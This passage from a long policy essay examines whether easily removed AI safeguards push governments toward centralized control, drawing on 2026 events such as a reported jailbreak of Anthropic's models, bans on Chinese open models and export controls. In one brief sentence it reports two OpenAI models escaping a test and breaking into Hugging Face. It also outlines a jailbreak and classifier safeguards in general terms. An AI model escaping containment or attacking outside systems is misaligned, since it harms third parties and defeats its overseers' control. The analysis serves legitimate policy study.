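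The two sides disagreed about that. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar and still an outside adviser, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the jailbreak. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that officials acted only after Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model.

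Anthropic described a much smaller problem. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published on the day of the order, the company said that the technique essentially consisted of asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. It said the demonstration had turned up a few simple, known vulnerabilities. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic's fuller account 18 days later, added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. But when the company tried the same tasks on weaker models, several found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including its own small model Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit.

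Anthropic also explained why a real jailbreak might do no harm. Classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers, guard Fable against misuse. The company set them to block many requests that are probably innocent so that few dangerous ones would get through. A user who gets past the classifiers may therefore get only help that Anthropic considers safe but had blocked as a precaution. Anthropic said the reported jailbreak was of this kind.

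The available evidence favors Anthropic's account of this jailbreak. The company had a large financial stake, but it named the models that could do the same work, so outsiders could check its claim. Commerce gave no public evidence that the flaw was serious. According to Anthropic, Commerce's own testing center, CAISI, examined both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

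Anthropic and Commerce also seem to have used different standards. Anthropic asked what the jailbreak added to the tools people already had, which is the question of marginal risk from step 3. Commerce apparently acted because the safeguards had failed, regardless of what other models could do. Anthropic warned that applying this standard to everyone would halt new releases by every leading developer. Open-weight models could hardly meet it. A government that applied the 12 June standard to all models would have had to take step 4 that same summer.

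### The terms of restoration

Commerce relaxed the order in stages, first letting Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected American organizations on 26 June. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote to the company that their talks had made "significant progress", according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that more than 100 companies and federal agencies regained access this way. Commerce lifted the controls on both versions on 30 June, and Fable returned to the public the next day.

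In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. When it blocks a request, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead. The classifier also blocks ordinary programmers' harmless coding work more often than before.

Anthropic promised to give officials early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and to assign staff to help with the testing. It also promised to tell the government about significant jailbreaks and to share new safeguards for independent testing. It began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a common scale for jailbreak severity. A jailbreak would score higher if it gave attackers something that other tools do not, worked for many kinds of attack, took little skill to use and was easy to find. Under such a scale, a government would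 at least have to state how severe a flaw was before acting on it.

The episode increased the state's control over one developer but left the number of developers unchanged. Anthropic now shows its strongest models to officials in advance, and Bove notes the continuing risk that the government could switch them off again. This is centralization in the sense of a state directing firms, and it began when a safeguard failed. But the model involved was closed, so the state gained this control without steps 1 and 4.

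### Proposals to ban Chinese open models

Kimi K3 alarmed Silicon Valley when it appeared in July because it performed almost as well as the best American models at a fraction of the price. Some officials wanted to stop American companies from using it. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* describes their earlier attempts to restrict Chinese AI. In 2025 the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese AI companies on its Entity List, which would have barred Americans from accessing them without a license. It also drafted rules against Chinese open models under its powers to protect supply chains. The National Security Agency (NSA) and the White House's cyber office considered a public warning about Chinese AI companies. The White House also considered an executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed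 security and accepted liability for breaches.

That last proposal comes closest to Howard's scenario, in which the public loses access to models because their safety must be guaranteed. A cloud company that had to guarantee the security of a model it did not build would probably have stopped offering it. But officials who worried about stifling innovation blocked all four efforts. By July 2026 some of those officials, including the adviser Sriram Krishnan, had left the government, and officials focused on national security had become more influential.

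The new round went further. The White House chief of staff, the treasury secretary and the commerce secretary spent weeks discussing what to do, according to a *New York Times* investigation summarized in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. Their options included sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese makers of open models.

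These measures would have limited what American companies could do with Chinese models, but none would have stopped Moonshot from publishing weights. Officials and others gave several reasons for them, such as hidden backdoors, general cybersecurity fears and the theft of American technology. Only some of the cybersecurity fears concerned removable refusals. Amodei pointed out in Anthropic's July statement that a ban on business use would do nothing about misuse, because criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Even a successful ban would therefore have been weak evidence for step 4. It would have restricted models based on where they came from, and would not have restricted an American model whose refusals had been removed.

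Opponents organized quickly. On 24 July, three days before Moonshot published K3's weights, 25 companies and organizations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, released the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. They made the argument about defenders and also warned that concentrating advanced AI in a few closed models creates single points of failure and leaves critical technology with a few providers. They asked policymakers to avoid premature restrictions. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, leaving Anthropic as the most prominent company that had not signed, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*.

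Amodei replied on 27 July that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He preferred chip controls, action against industrial-scale distillation and mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models. But an unnamed source close to the administration told Axios that every three to five months, leading AI labs or their allies had proposed banning open models. The *New York Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals, but OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman said he had not been part of any conversation with the administration about banning Chinese open models.

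These accounts do not necessarily conflict. A company can ask for penalties against a Chinese rival that copied its model and still not want to ban open weights everywhere. But the penalties would also remove a cheap competitor, which is why Sacks and others distrusted the request.

After the outcry, the administration backed off "for now", in The Decoder's words, and turned to making American models more competitive, but it still objected to copying. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable, but also said that legitimate distillation has a vital role in open innovation. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* reports that Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, threatened sanctions and Entity List designations for large, covert operations. In September, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including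 Moonshot, of industrial-scale distillation, according to The Next Web. This policy would not penalize a Chinese developer that trained its model without copying, even if anyone could remove the model's safeguards.

### The White House framework

The administration was meanwhile building its first system for reviewing advanced models, which Trump had ordered on 2 June, ten days before the letter to Anthropic. Under the order, developers can volunteer a model for government review before other trusted partners receive it. The relevant section explicitly does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance for developing or releasing new models, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. The Commerce Department then used an older law to take a released model away from its users.

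Officials presented the finished framework to AI companies on 4 August. It covers closed models and states that nothing in it restricts open models after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*. The exemption may be temporary. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials told the companies they were considering adding open models later.

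The White House decided not to publish the framework, so outsiders cannot check its details. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) notes that the public does not know which models it covers, what thresholds it uses or who gets early access. The director of the NSA decides whether the framework covers a model, using benchmarks that may be classified. On 9 September a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to release the text (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

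The exemption reverses the logic of step 4. Officials review closed models, which developers can still correct after release, but exempt open-weight models, which nobody can recall. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, illustrates this with two Meta models. During a test, a contractor's mistake let Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 onto the internet, where it altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2, which would therefore face less scrutiny than Muse Spark 1.1 under the exemption. A developer could also avoid the government's review by publishing a model's weights.

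MacCarthy considers the framework voluntary "in name only", because any company that refuses risks an order like the one Anthropic received. If that is right, the difference in treatment matters more than it would if companies could freely refuse.

### The September Accord

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump had just made "super intelligence" the government's official term for AI. The signatories agreed that developers of frontier models should monitor their models for dangerous abilities during training and deployment. An internal team should check that these controls work, an outside auditor should check them again, and an independent board committee should oversee the process. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord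 creates no new regulatory requirements, though it mentions that laws might eventually make sense.

The terms Mascellino describes neither restrict the publication of weights nor exempt open models, so as written they require Meta and Nvidia to apply the same controls to open models as to closed ones. The companies can meet most of these requirements before release, but not the duty to monitor a model in use.

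Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. Amodei called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The White House has since added deadlines. Reuters reported on 3 December that the six companies had agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027 and could still include terms for open weights.

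### Why the two models got different treatment

One explanation is that the government acted where it could. Anthropic switched off both versions of its model within hours of receiving a letter. The government could not have shut down K3 with a letter, because Moonshot is a Chinese company and everyone who downloaded the weights keeps a copy. American export rules also generally exempt technology that anyone can freely obtain. A contributor to Just Security argues that export controls can delay a technology's spread but are unlikely to succeed once open-weight releases have distributed it worldwide.

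Enforceability explains a lot about K3, but it does not explain why the framework exempts American open models. Before Meta publishes a model's weights, officials could review it as easily as any closed model. If they had cared mainly about enforceability, they would have had reason to require that review.

K3 was also less dangerous than Mythos 5. It was well behind the best closed models at hacking in the American and British tests described under step 1, and Mythos 5 was stronger than any model before it. Officials may have feared that the jailbreak was the first sign of wider failures in the safeguards around Mythos. That would have been a reason for caution, but on Anthropic's evidence the reported technique unlocked only capabilities that Kimi K2.7 already had.

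Commercial pressure explains the exemption better. Many American companies rely on cheap open models, and Nvidia gains when customers of every size run models on their own hardware. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open weights letter* points out that these customers have no in-house chip program to replace Nvidia's chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump, Bessent and Lutnick in the week before officials presented the framework. The *New York Times* reported that the administration changed course after the industry protested, and the order of events is consistent with that. Commercial pressure also helped Anthropic. Rozenshtein noted during the suspension that a long ban on a leading model could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry, and that risk gave Commerce a reason to settle.

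The protesters succeeded partly by warning about centralization. Sacks wrote that the leading closed labs, "already a duopoly" by revenue, wanted the government to eliminate their open-source competition. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution concluded that the administration seemed more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly than of Chinese competition. The six-step argument relies on a government continuing to add controls regardless of where they lead. In July 2026, the prospect of an oligopoly helped stop officials at step 4.

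Rivalry with China affected the two cases differently. Amazon's report led the White House to worry about China's access to the model, according to RANE's *Anthropic Export Controls Chill U.S. AI Industry* (2026). This would explain why Commerce barred foreigners instead of, for example, demanding stricter filters for everyone. That worry did not apply to K3, which China already had. But fear of China does not explain why the order also shut out every ally, including Britain. Dean Ball, a former official in the same administration, found it absurd to favor selling advanced chips to China while denying Britain the best American models.

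The remaining explanation is the administration's quarrel with Anthropic. In February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using the company's models because it refused to let the Pentagon use them for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then declared the company a "supply chain risk", and Anthropic sued. After the June order, the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated. The government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. In July two OpenAI models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, which counted 17,600 hacking actions in five days. The government responded to this and similar incidents with self-regulation under the Accord. The contrast with the June order is striking, even though an export order would have been a poor remedy for an accident inside a company's own laboratory.

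Some observers thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself, because it had called an earlier version of Mythos too dangerous to release broadly. The security researcher Peter Girnus said that a government will eventually believe a company that describes its product as a munition (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Officials who took the company's warnings seriously would have had a reason to act even if they held no grudge against it.

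Several of these causes probably worked together. The quarrel best explains why Commerce chose Anthropic, and enforceability best explains why a single letter was enough. Commercial pressure and the fear of an oligopoly best explain why open models escaped review. Two cases under one administration are too few to separate these causes with much confidence. If Commerce suspended another company's closed model over a similar flaw, the quarrel would look less important. If an American company prepared to publish weights as capable as Mythos and officials still did nothing, they could hardly claim that they had been unable to act.

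### Whether a ban on dangerous open weights could work

Governments might still be wrong to leave open weights unrestricted. MacCarthy opposes a general ban on them, but argues that a safety review must be enforceable, so a government should ban any model that fails, open or closed. The usual objection is that only honest users would obey a ban, because others would download the weights anyway. MacCarthy replies that people said the same about gun bans, and that those bans have made many countries safer. Most users get weights from a site such as Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which are subject to American law.

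The comparison with guns is imperfect because a gun, unlike a model file, can't be copied for free. But MacCarthy is right about models as large as K3, which few people can run on their own equipment. If hosting sites and cloud companies refused to carry such a model, most amateurs would lose access even if the file still circulated elsewhere. A ban would do much less to restrict a model small enough to run on a laptop, and little to stop a state or a large criminal group with its own hardware. The people it would stop are roughly the unskilled attackers who matter most in step 3.

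MacCarthy also rejects the argument that safety reviews of open models are pointless because anyone can remove the approved version's safeguards. He points out that users can get around the safeguards of closed models too, and nobody concludes that closed models should have none. He is right, but a closed developer can repair a failure after release. For an open model, reviewers would have to test the version with its safeguards removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and assess what it adds to existing tools. A model that passed could be released even though its refusals can be removed, and only models that failed would need a ban. That would be a far narrower restriction than "governments must restrict the release of weights" suggests.

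The American record therefore counts heavily against the word "must" in step 4. Officials knew that anyone could remove an open model's safeguards, and they still chose not to adopt proposed restrictions. It is harder to judge whether restrictions are likely in the future. A single disaster might be enough to change the policy, since officials made these choices before anyone had publicly traced a catastrophic attack to a model with its safeguards removed. The exemption for open models can also end without an act of Congress, and some of the officials who blocked the 2025 proposals have left.

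A ban would also leave the model available abroad unless the United States reached an agreement with China. MacCarthy concedes that American law cannot easily reach foreign servers, developers and customers, and hopes that such an agreement would close this gap.

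## Step 5: whether a leaky restriction leads to a stricter one

A national ban on dangerous open weights would leak. Step 5 is the claim that the government would then go on to control chips, training and users. But governments have sometimes tightened leaky rules and sometimes abandoned them, depending largely on who loses from the leak and who would pay for enforcement. The US government has already tightened one leaky AI control, its limits on chip exports, but its stated aim was to keep computing power from China.

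### When slippery slopes are real

People who make a slippery slope argument oppose one decision because it might lead to another. The usual reply is that people who can stop now can also stop later. The law professor Eugene Volokh (2003), in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, objected that different people may make the later decision. A voter who likes a mild rule and hates a strict one therefore has to consider how everyone else will vote once the mild rule exists.

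Rizzo and Whitman (2003), in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, say that a first step makes a later one more likely, without making it inevitable or even highly likely. A slippery-slope argument can therefore support the claim that fragile safeguards make centralization more likely, but not that they make it inevitable.

One restriction often doesn't lead to a stricter one. On his blog, The Volokh Conspiracy, Volokh grants that a slippery slope is unlikely if voters are fully rational, have unlimited time for politics and have "single-peaked" preferences, meaning that they like an option less the further it is from their favorite. Suppose that 30% of voters want no street cameras, 40% want simple cameras, and 30% want cameras with face recognition and stored video. The middle group can vote with the last group to install cameras, then with the first group to keep them simple.

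The need for enforcement can upset this. Volokh's example is a ban on marijuana. Some people would rather keep the drug legal, but if a ban passes, they want the police to enforce it strictly, because they think that when everyone ignores one law, people lose respect for all laws. William Howard Taft opposed national Prohibition because he thought it would be hard to enforce. Once it was law, he supported harsh enforcement, including wiretaps without a warrant.

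Volokh gives several reasons why this attitude is common. People resent lawbreakers who get away with it. A ban also drives out the most law-abiding sellers, and voters have less sympathy for those who remain. Politicians who backed a failing rule would rather say it needs more enforcement than admit a mistake. All of this could happen after a ban on open weights. Meta and Nvidia would obey it, which would leave anonymous accounts and foreign companies as the main publishers, and few American voters would object to a crackdown on them.

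Flouting a rule can also discredit it. Volokh notes that open violation of Prohibition eventually persuaded many people to support repeal.

The second mechanism, which includes the need for enforcement as one case, is that some people prefer either extreme to a weak compromise. In the camera example, a taxpayer might think cameras cost too much but, once the city has bought them, want face recognition too so that the money is well spent. This preference is "multi-peaked" because it is high at both ends and low in the middle. In AI policy, a legislator might oppose any limit on open weights because it would handicap American developers, but still prefer worldwide chip controls to a ban that stops only Americans from publishing weights while Chinese models circulate freely. If enough people think this way, the compromise is unstable.

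### A vote on three options

Suppose a legislature can choose no control, a leaky control or a strict control. The leaky control bans publishing dangerous model weights domestically. The strict control adds licenses for chips and large training runs, and checks on users. Any change needs 55% of the vote, because changing a law is harder than keeping it. The shares below are the ones Volokh invented for the marijuana example.

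| Group | Share | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | None | Leaky | Strict |
| 2 | 20% | None | Strict | Leaky |
| 3 | 20% | Leaky | None | Strict |
| 4 | 10% | Leaky | Strict | None |
| 5 | 10% | Strict | None | Leaky |
| 6 | 30% | Strict | Leaky | None |

A move straight from no control to strict control fails, because only groups 4, 5 and 6 prefer it, and they have 50% of the vote. The leaky control passes with 60%, from groups 3, 4 and 6. Groups 2, 5 and 6 prefer the strict control to the leaky one, so the strict control then passes, also with 60%. An attempt to repeal it fails, because only groups 1, 2 and 3 would vote for repeal, and they have 50%. No group's preferences have changed, but group 3 voted for the leaky control, its first choice, and ended up with the strict control, its last choice.

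Groups 5 and 6 vote for strict control whether the alternative is no control or a leaky one. Group 4, which likes the leaky control but prefers a strict one to none, joins them only against no control. Group 2, which wants no control but prefers a strict one to a leaky one, joins them only against the leaky control. So the slide can happen only if group 2 is larger than group 4. If half of group 2 stopped caring about the leaks, strict control would get only 50% of the vote against the leaky one, which would stay in place.

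Suppose instead that group 3 decides, after seeing the leaks, that the leaky control isn't worth having. Groups 1, 2, 3 and 5 would then vote for repeal, giving it 60%. But the strict control would still get 60% against the leaky one. Whichever proposal came up first would pass, and the other could not replace it afterward, because voters are split evenly between repeal and the strict control. A leaky control could therefore lead to either outcome, depending on who sets the agenda and what is in the news at the time.

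### Copy protection

Two earlier controls on digital goods that anyone could copy ended in opposite ways. In the 1980s, software publishers sold programs on copy-protected disks, and other companies sold programs that defeated the protection. In *Vault v. Quaid* (1988), a federal appeals court found one of these programs lawful, partly because customers could use it to make the backup copies that copyright law allowed.

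Ten years later, Congress passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. It bans breaking the technical locks that control access to copyrighted works. It also bans distributing tools for breaking them, even if the distributor never copies anything illegally. A first offense committed for profit can bring up to five years in prison. Congress passed the law partly because of leaks and partly because a 1996 treaty had committed the United States to protecting such locks.

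People got around the stricter rule as well. In 1999 programmers released DeCSS, a short program that unlocked DVDs. Film studios sued the hacker magazine *2600*, and the courts ordered it to stop posting the program or linking to copies. By then the program had spread widely online, and protesters were wearing the code on T-shirts.

The next step was a bill, introduced by Senator Ernest Hollings in 2002, that would have required manufacturers to build approved copy protection into digital devices, including personal computers. Technology companies fought it, and it never came to a vote. The Federal Communications Commission tried to impose a narrower requirement on digital television receivers, but in 2005 a court ruled that it had no authority to do that. Record companies gave up on copy protection for music downloads, and by 2009 Apple was selling songs from all the major labels without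 it.

### Encryption

The American government long classified strong encryption as a munition, so companies needed a license to export it. They could easily get one only for products with short keys, typically 40 bits. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, or about a trillion. In 1995 a French researcher broke one in about eight days by trying possible values on idle computers.

Strong encryption spread abroad despite the rule. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon left the country over the internet. Prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years before dropping the case in 1996. Supporters also printed PGP's source code as a book, which they could legally export, and volunteers overseas scanned it back into a computer. By 1999 a George Washington University survey had counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries.

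Officials first responded to the leaky export rule as Volokh's mechanism would predict, and Congress came close to regulating what encryption Americans could use at home. In 1993 the Clinton administration promoted the Clipper chip, which encrypted phone calls with keys the government could obtain, but few people bought it. From 1996 the administration let companies export somewhat stronger products if they promised to build in a way for the authorities to recover keys. The FBI's director then pressed for controls inside the United States. In 1997 one House committee approved a bill to ban the domestic sale of encryption without government access, while another rejected a similar proposal.

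But Congress never passed the ban. In January 2000 the administration allowed companies to export encryption with keys of any length to most countries after a single technical review. Programmers could post source code publicly if they notified the government.

### What decided the direction

Both rules leaked badly, and both leaks led to demands for stricter rules. The two cases differed in who was harmed. Illegal copying hurt film studios and record companies, which were organized and wanted enforcement, while the ban on tools mostly burdened scattered users and small software makers. When Hollings proposed to put the burden on computer manufacturers, an industry larger than Hollywood, enforcement went no further.

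The encryption rule hurt the large American software industry, which was losing sales to foreign rivals whose products were just as strong. Banks and online shops also needed strong encryption for their own security, so a stricter rule would have done obvious damage. The FBI and the intelligence agencies wanted more control, but no industry with comparable losses was on their side.

The courts had a less consistent effect. In 1999 an appeals panel ruled that the government's licensing rules for encryption source code violated freedom of speech. The court agreed to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. In the DeCSS case, another appeals court accepted that code is speech but still upheld the order against *2600*.

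Volokh thinks that constitutional rights can stop a slide toward stricter rules, and can also make a moderate rule easier to pass because its supporters no longer need to fear the extreme version. Vagle (2026) similarly argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing system for weights should include First Amendment protections, even though it is unclear whether weights count as speech. A written promise not to go further is a weaker safeguard. Trump's order of June 2026 included such a promise, but it did not prevent the suspension of Fable 5.

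A ban on open weights resembles the encryption case, because Nvidia, the cloud companies and thousands of businesses that use cheap models would bear the cost, and foreign suppliers would fill the gap. Distillation of a rival's model is closer to the copy protection case, because it hurts a few large American companies that want the government to act. If the comparison holds, the government should act more strictly against distillation than against open weights in general, which is roughly what the Trump administration has done since July. But two cases are a small sample. And if the strongest form of step 3 is true, a model stripped of its safeguards might kill thousands of people, which a pirated film or an encryption program could not, and commercial opposition might then count for less.

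### How a release restriction would leak

The first leak is foreign models, and most of the strongest open ones are currently Chinese. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, has no doubt that Beijing could stop their release, and infers that officials did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. Open models put Chinese technology into products around the world, which helps China's reputation and may bring business to its cloud companies.

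American chip controls, which are meant to slow Chinese developers, may even encourage these releases. Webster points out that Chinese startups don't have enough chips to serve their users while also training their next models. Publishing the weights lets customers run a model on their own hardware instead of the startup's.

The second leak is theft. Even Kimi K3 would fit on a portable drive, so a thief who gets into a developer's network needs to succeed only once. The third is distillation, in which a competitor copies some of a closed model's abilities by asking it enough questions, even though the operator never published the weights. The operator can close suspicious accounts, but the competitor can spread its requests over many accounts that look like ordinary customers. To stop distillation reliably, the operator would have to know who its users are, so a restriction on publishing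 weights can lead to identity checks on users.

The fourth leak is the falling cost of training. Governments often decide which models to regulate by the number of calculations used to train them. But developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the computing needed for a given level of performance in language models was halving about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. That is a gain of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8 times a year. Rounding this to three, a model that needs N₀ calculations today will need

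N(t) = N₀ / 3ᵗ

after *t* years. If N₀ is 10²⁶, an equally capable model will need 10²⁶/27, or about 3.7 × 10²⁴, in three years. At the slow end of Epoch's range it would need 1.7 × 10²⁵, and at the fast end 6.8 × 10²³. A rule with a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ would miss the new model in every case. At the threefold rate, the model would also slip under Europe's threshold of 10²⁵ in a little over two years.

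The price falls even faster because chips also improve. If a dollar buys 30% more computing each year, the two trends together will cut the price of a $100 million training run to about $1.7 million in three years. Many more companies, and some criminal groups, could afford that.

A regulator could keep up by dividing the threshold by three every year, but each cut would give it more developers to supervise. After ten years the threshold would be about 1.7 × 10²¹. A single processor doing 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, roughly what a good gaming card can do now, would reach that in under seven months. Enforcing the threshold would then mean policing personal computers, as Howard and Shavit warned in 2023.

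Nobody knows whether efficiency will keep improving this fast for a decade. More importantly, a regulator doesn't have to keep restricting every old ability as it gets cheaper. If defenders have repaired the flaws that a model could exploit three years earlier, later models with the same abilities can become cheap without doing much harm, and the rule can stay focused on the newest models. This works better for software than for disease, where defenses take longer to build. Falling costs push a government toward total control only if it has to permanently deny an ability to everyone.

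The fifth leak is training spread over many sites, which makes a large run harder to notice. Ordinary training needs very fast connections between chips, but newer methods let each site work by itself and exchange results only occasionally. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used computers across three continents to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters. Training on a trillion tokens took about 6 × 10²² calculations, by the usual estimate of six calculations per parameter for each token of text. The run showed that the method works, but it was about 1,700 times smaller than 10²⁶ calculations, so the method was still far from producing a frontier model.

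### Chip controls and the remote-access rule

The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips since October 2022, and these rules show how repeated leaks can lead to stricter control. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the trend as a long expansion "in fits and starts". The January 2025 rule on closed models' weights, from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). It would also have required licenses to export advanced chips nearly anywhere. The Trump administration decided not to enforce the rule after industry and American allies protested. It loosened its policy further in January 2026, when BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for sales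 to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200.

American policy then changed direction again. Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could rent time on them in other countries, and a rule to stop this took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a license to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows that a data center will use them to provide significant computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, or in another country under an American arms embargo. Data centers that already do this have 90 days to get a license or face restrictions on future exports. The rule also requires licenses for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, and the stated reason is the risk that buyers would pass chips on. Certain American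 customers are exempt from this last requirement.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units, calculated by multiplying a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. Running at 40% of their top speed at 16-bit precision, that many would take more than ten years to do 10²⁶ calculations, but under five months to do 3.7 × 10²⁴. At a threefold yearly gain, 3.7 × 10²⁴ calculations would be enough in three years to train a model that takes 10²⁶ today, so even customers below the limit could train one. The rule also covers the fifth leak, because it counts data centers together if their operators link them to share work.

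According to the BIS (2026) announcement, the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls it the first policy response to the scandal involving Jensen Huang, by then Nvidia's former chief executive. Neither explanation involves models that answer dangerous questions.

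This is good evidence for Volokh's mechanism. A control leaked, the leak embarrassed the government, and officials extended the control to more countries and to a new kind of transaction. But it does little to show that fragile safeguards drive the process. The chip rules date from the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Morrison Foerster describes them as part of an effort to limit Chinese companies' access to the computing needed for frontier AI, whether military or civilian. The US government would have the same reason to restrict chips even if nobody could remove a model's refusals.

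The November rule tightened export controls on chips but formally removed the 2025 control on closed models' weights, which was the government's only export control written for weights.

Another of Volokh's mechanisms suggests that chip controls could still matter for step 5. A first rule can make the next one easier by giving the government information, tools, experience or legal powers. A register of gun owners, for example, would make a later gun ban much easier to enforce. To comply with the remote-access rule, data centers must identify their large customers and those customers' owners. Once they do this for Chinese customers, a government worried about misuse could extend the duty to all customers with little extra work. Much of the machinery that step 5 requires would then already exist because of the rivalry with China.

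### Distillation, data and soft pressure

The administration's complaints about distillation were also about copying rather than missing safeguards. Commentators have proposed further controls in the same spirit. Fedasiuk (2026) responded to Kimi K3 with *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*. American companies also build training datasets and sell them to Chinese developers, and *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) argues that officials could use existing law to stop these sales. A government that followed this advice would control one more ingredient of AI, for reasons that have little to do with misuse by strangers.

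Officials may also try to discourage the use of Chinese models without banning them. The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* describes a mix of purchasing rules, threats of sanctions and public pressure on companies that use them. Dean Ball, by then a strategist at OpenAI, predicted that vague warnings would create enough legal risk to make regulated companies avoid the models, while large cloud providers kept offering them. This control is leaky by design, and it could last for years because critics have no clear law to strengthen or repeal.

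Schiffer (2026) argues in *America Needs a New Theory of Technological Power* that export controls can no longer determine who leads in AI. Khawam (2026) accepts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of published weights, but thinks export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Chips are a better chokepoint than anything available in the encryption or copyright disputes, because they can't be downloaded. This makes strict control more feasible for AI than it was for PGP, and removes one of the reasons governments gave up in the past.

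### China's draft export list

China has come closest to citing the danger described in step 3. On 16 October 2026 its Ministry of Commerce (2026) and science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted exports, 23 of which concern AI, including models, agents and computing clusters. The draft would ban the export of technology for using AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and would require a license to export technology for AI-assisted searches for software flaws. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register before transferring any listed technology abroad.

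Xie and Huang's *Commerce Ministry Explains the Revised Export Catalogue* (2026), written for the state news agency Xinhua, reports that the ministry's spokesperson said tools for generating malicious code could be used to attack infrastructure, defense and government systems, and could endanger everyone if non-state groups obtained them. The spokesperson also said that the list targets no country and that other major economies have similar controls, according to Ifeng's transcript of the ministry's answers (2026). The News International's *China proposes tighter AI export controls amid US rivalry* (2026) instead connects the proposal to competition with Washington. Both motives are plausible, though fear of terrorism would not explain why the same draft covers solar panels.

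The exemptions show that Beijing is far from step 5. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or scientific papers. New open-source releases would qualify for automatic licenses, which the ministry says companies would get almost as soon as they applied. Xie and Huang also report that the controls would not cover foreigners who use a restricted model through a website, app or API. Installing such a model abroad would count as an export, but a Chinese company could get an automatic license to run it on its own foreign cloud, because the ministry considers the risk easier to control there.

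Chinese officials recognize that an operator can supervise a model on its own servers, yet they still plan to let companies publish weights with almost no delay. If they were following the logic of steps 4 and 5, they would have restricted open release first. An automatic license would let them intervene later, and an item on the banned part of the list presumably could not get one. In July the consultancy Trivium China described Beijing as moving to restrict how far its open models could spread, but the draft is much less restrictive than that.

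Webster thinks that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance openness against control. He doubts that fear of dissidents will settle the question, because the best models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware and anyone trying to reach many Chinese people online has to get past identity checks and surveillance. He thinks a serious cyber threat to Chinese interests is more likely to settle it. If Beijing did close its models for that reason, release restrictions would have spread to the largest source of open weights, and other countries would have one less leak to stop.

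### Treaties that cap training

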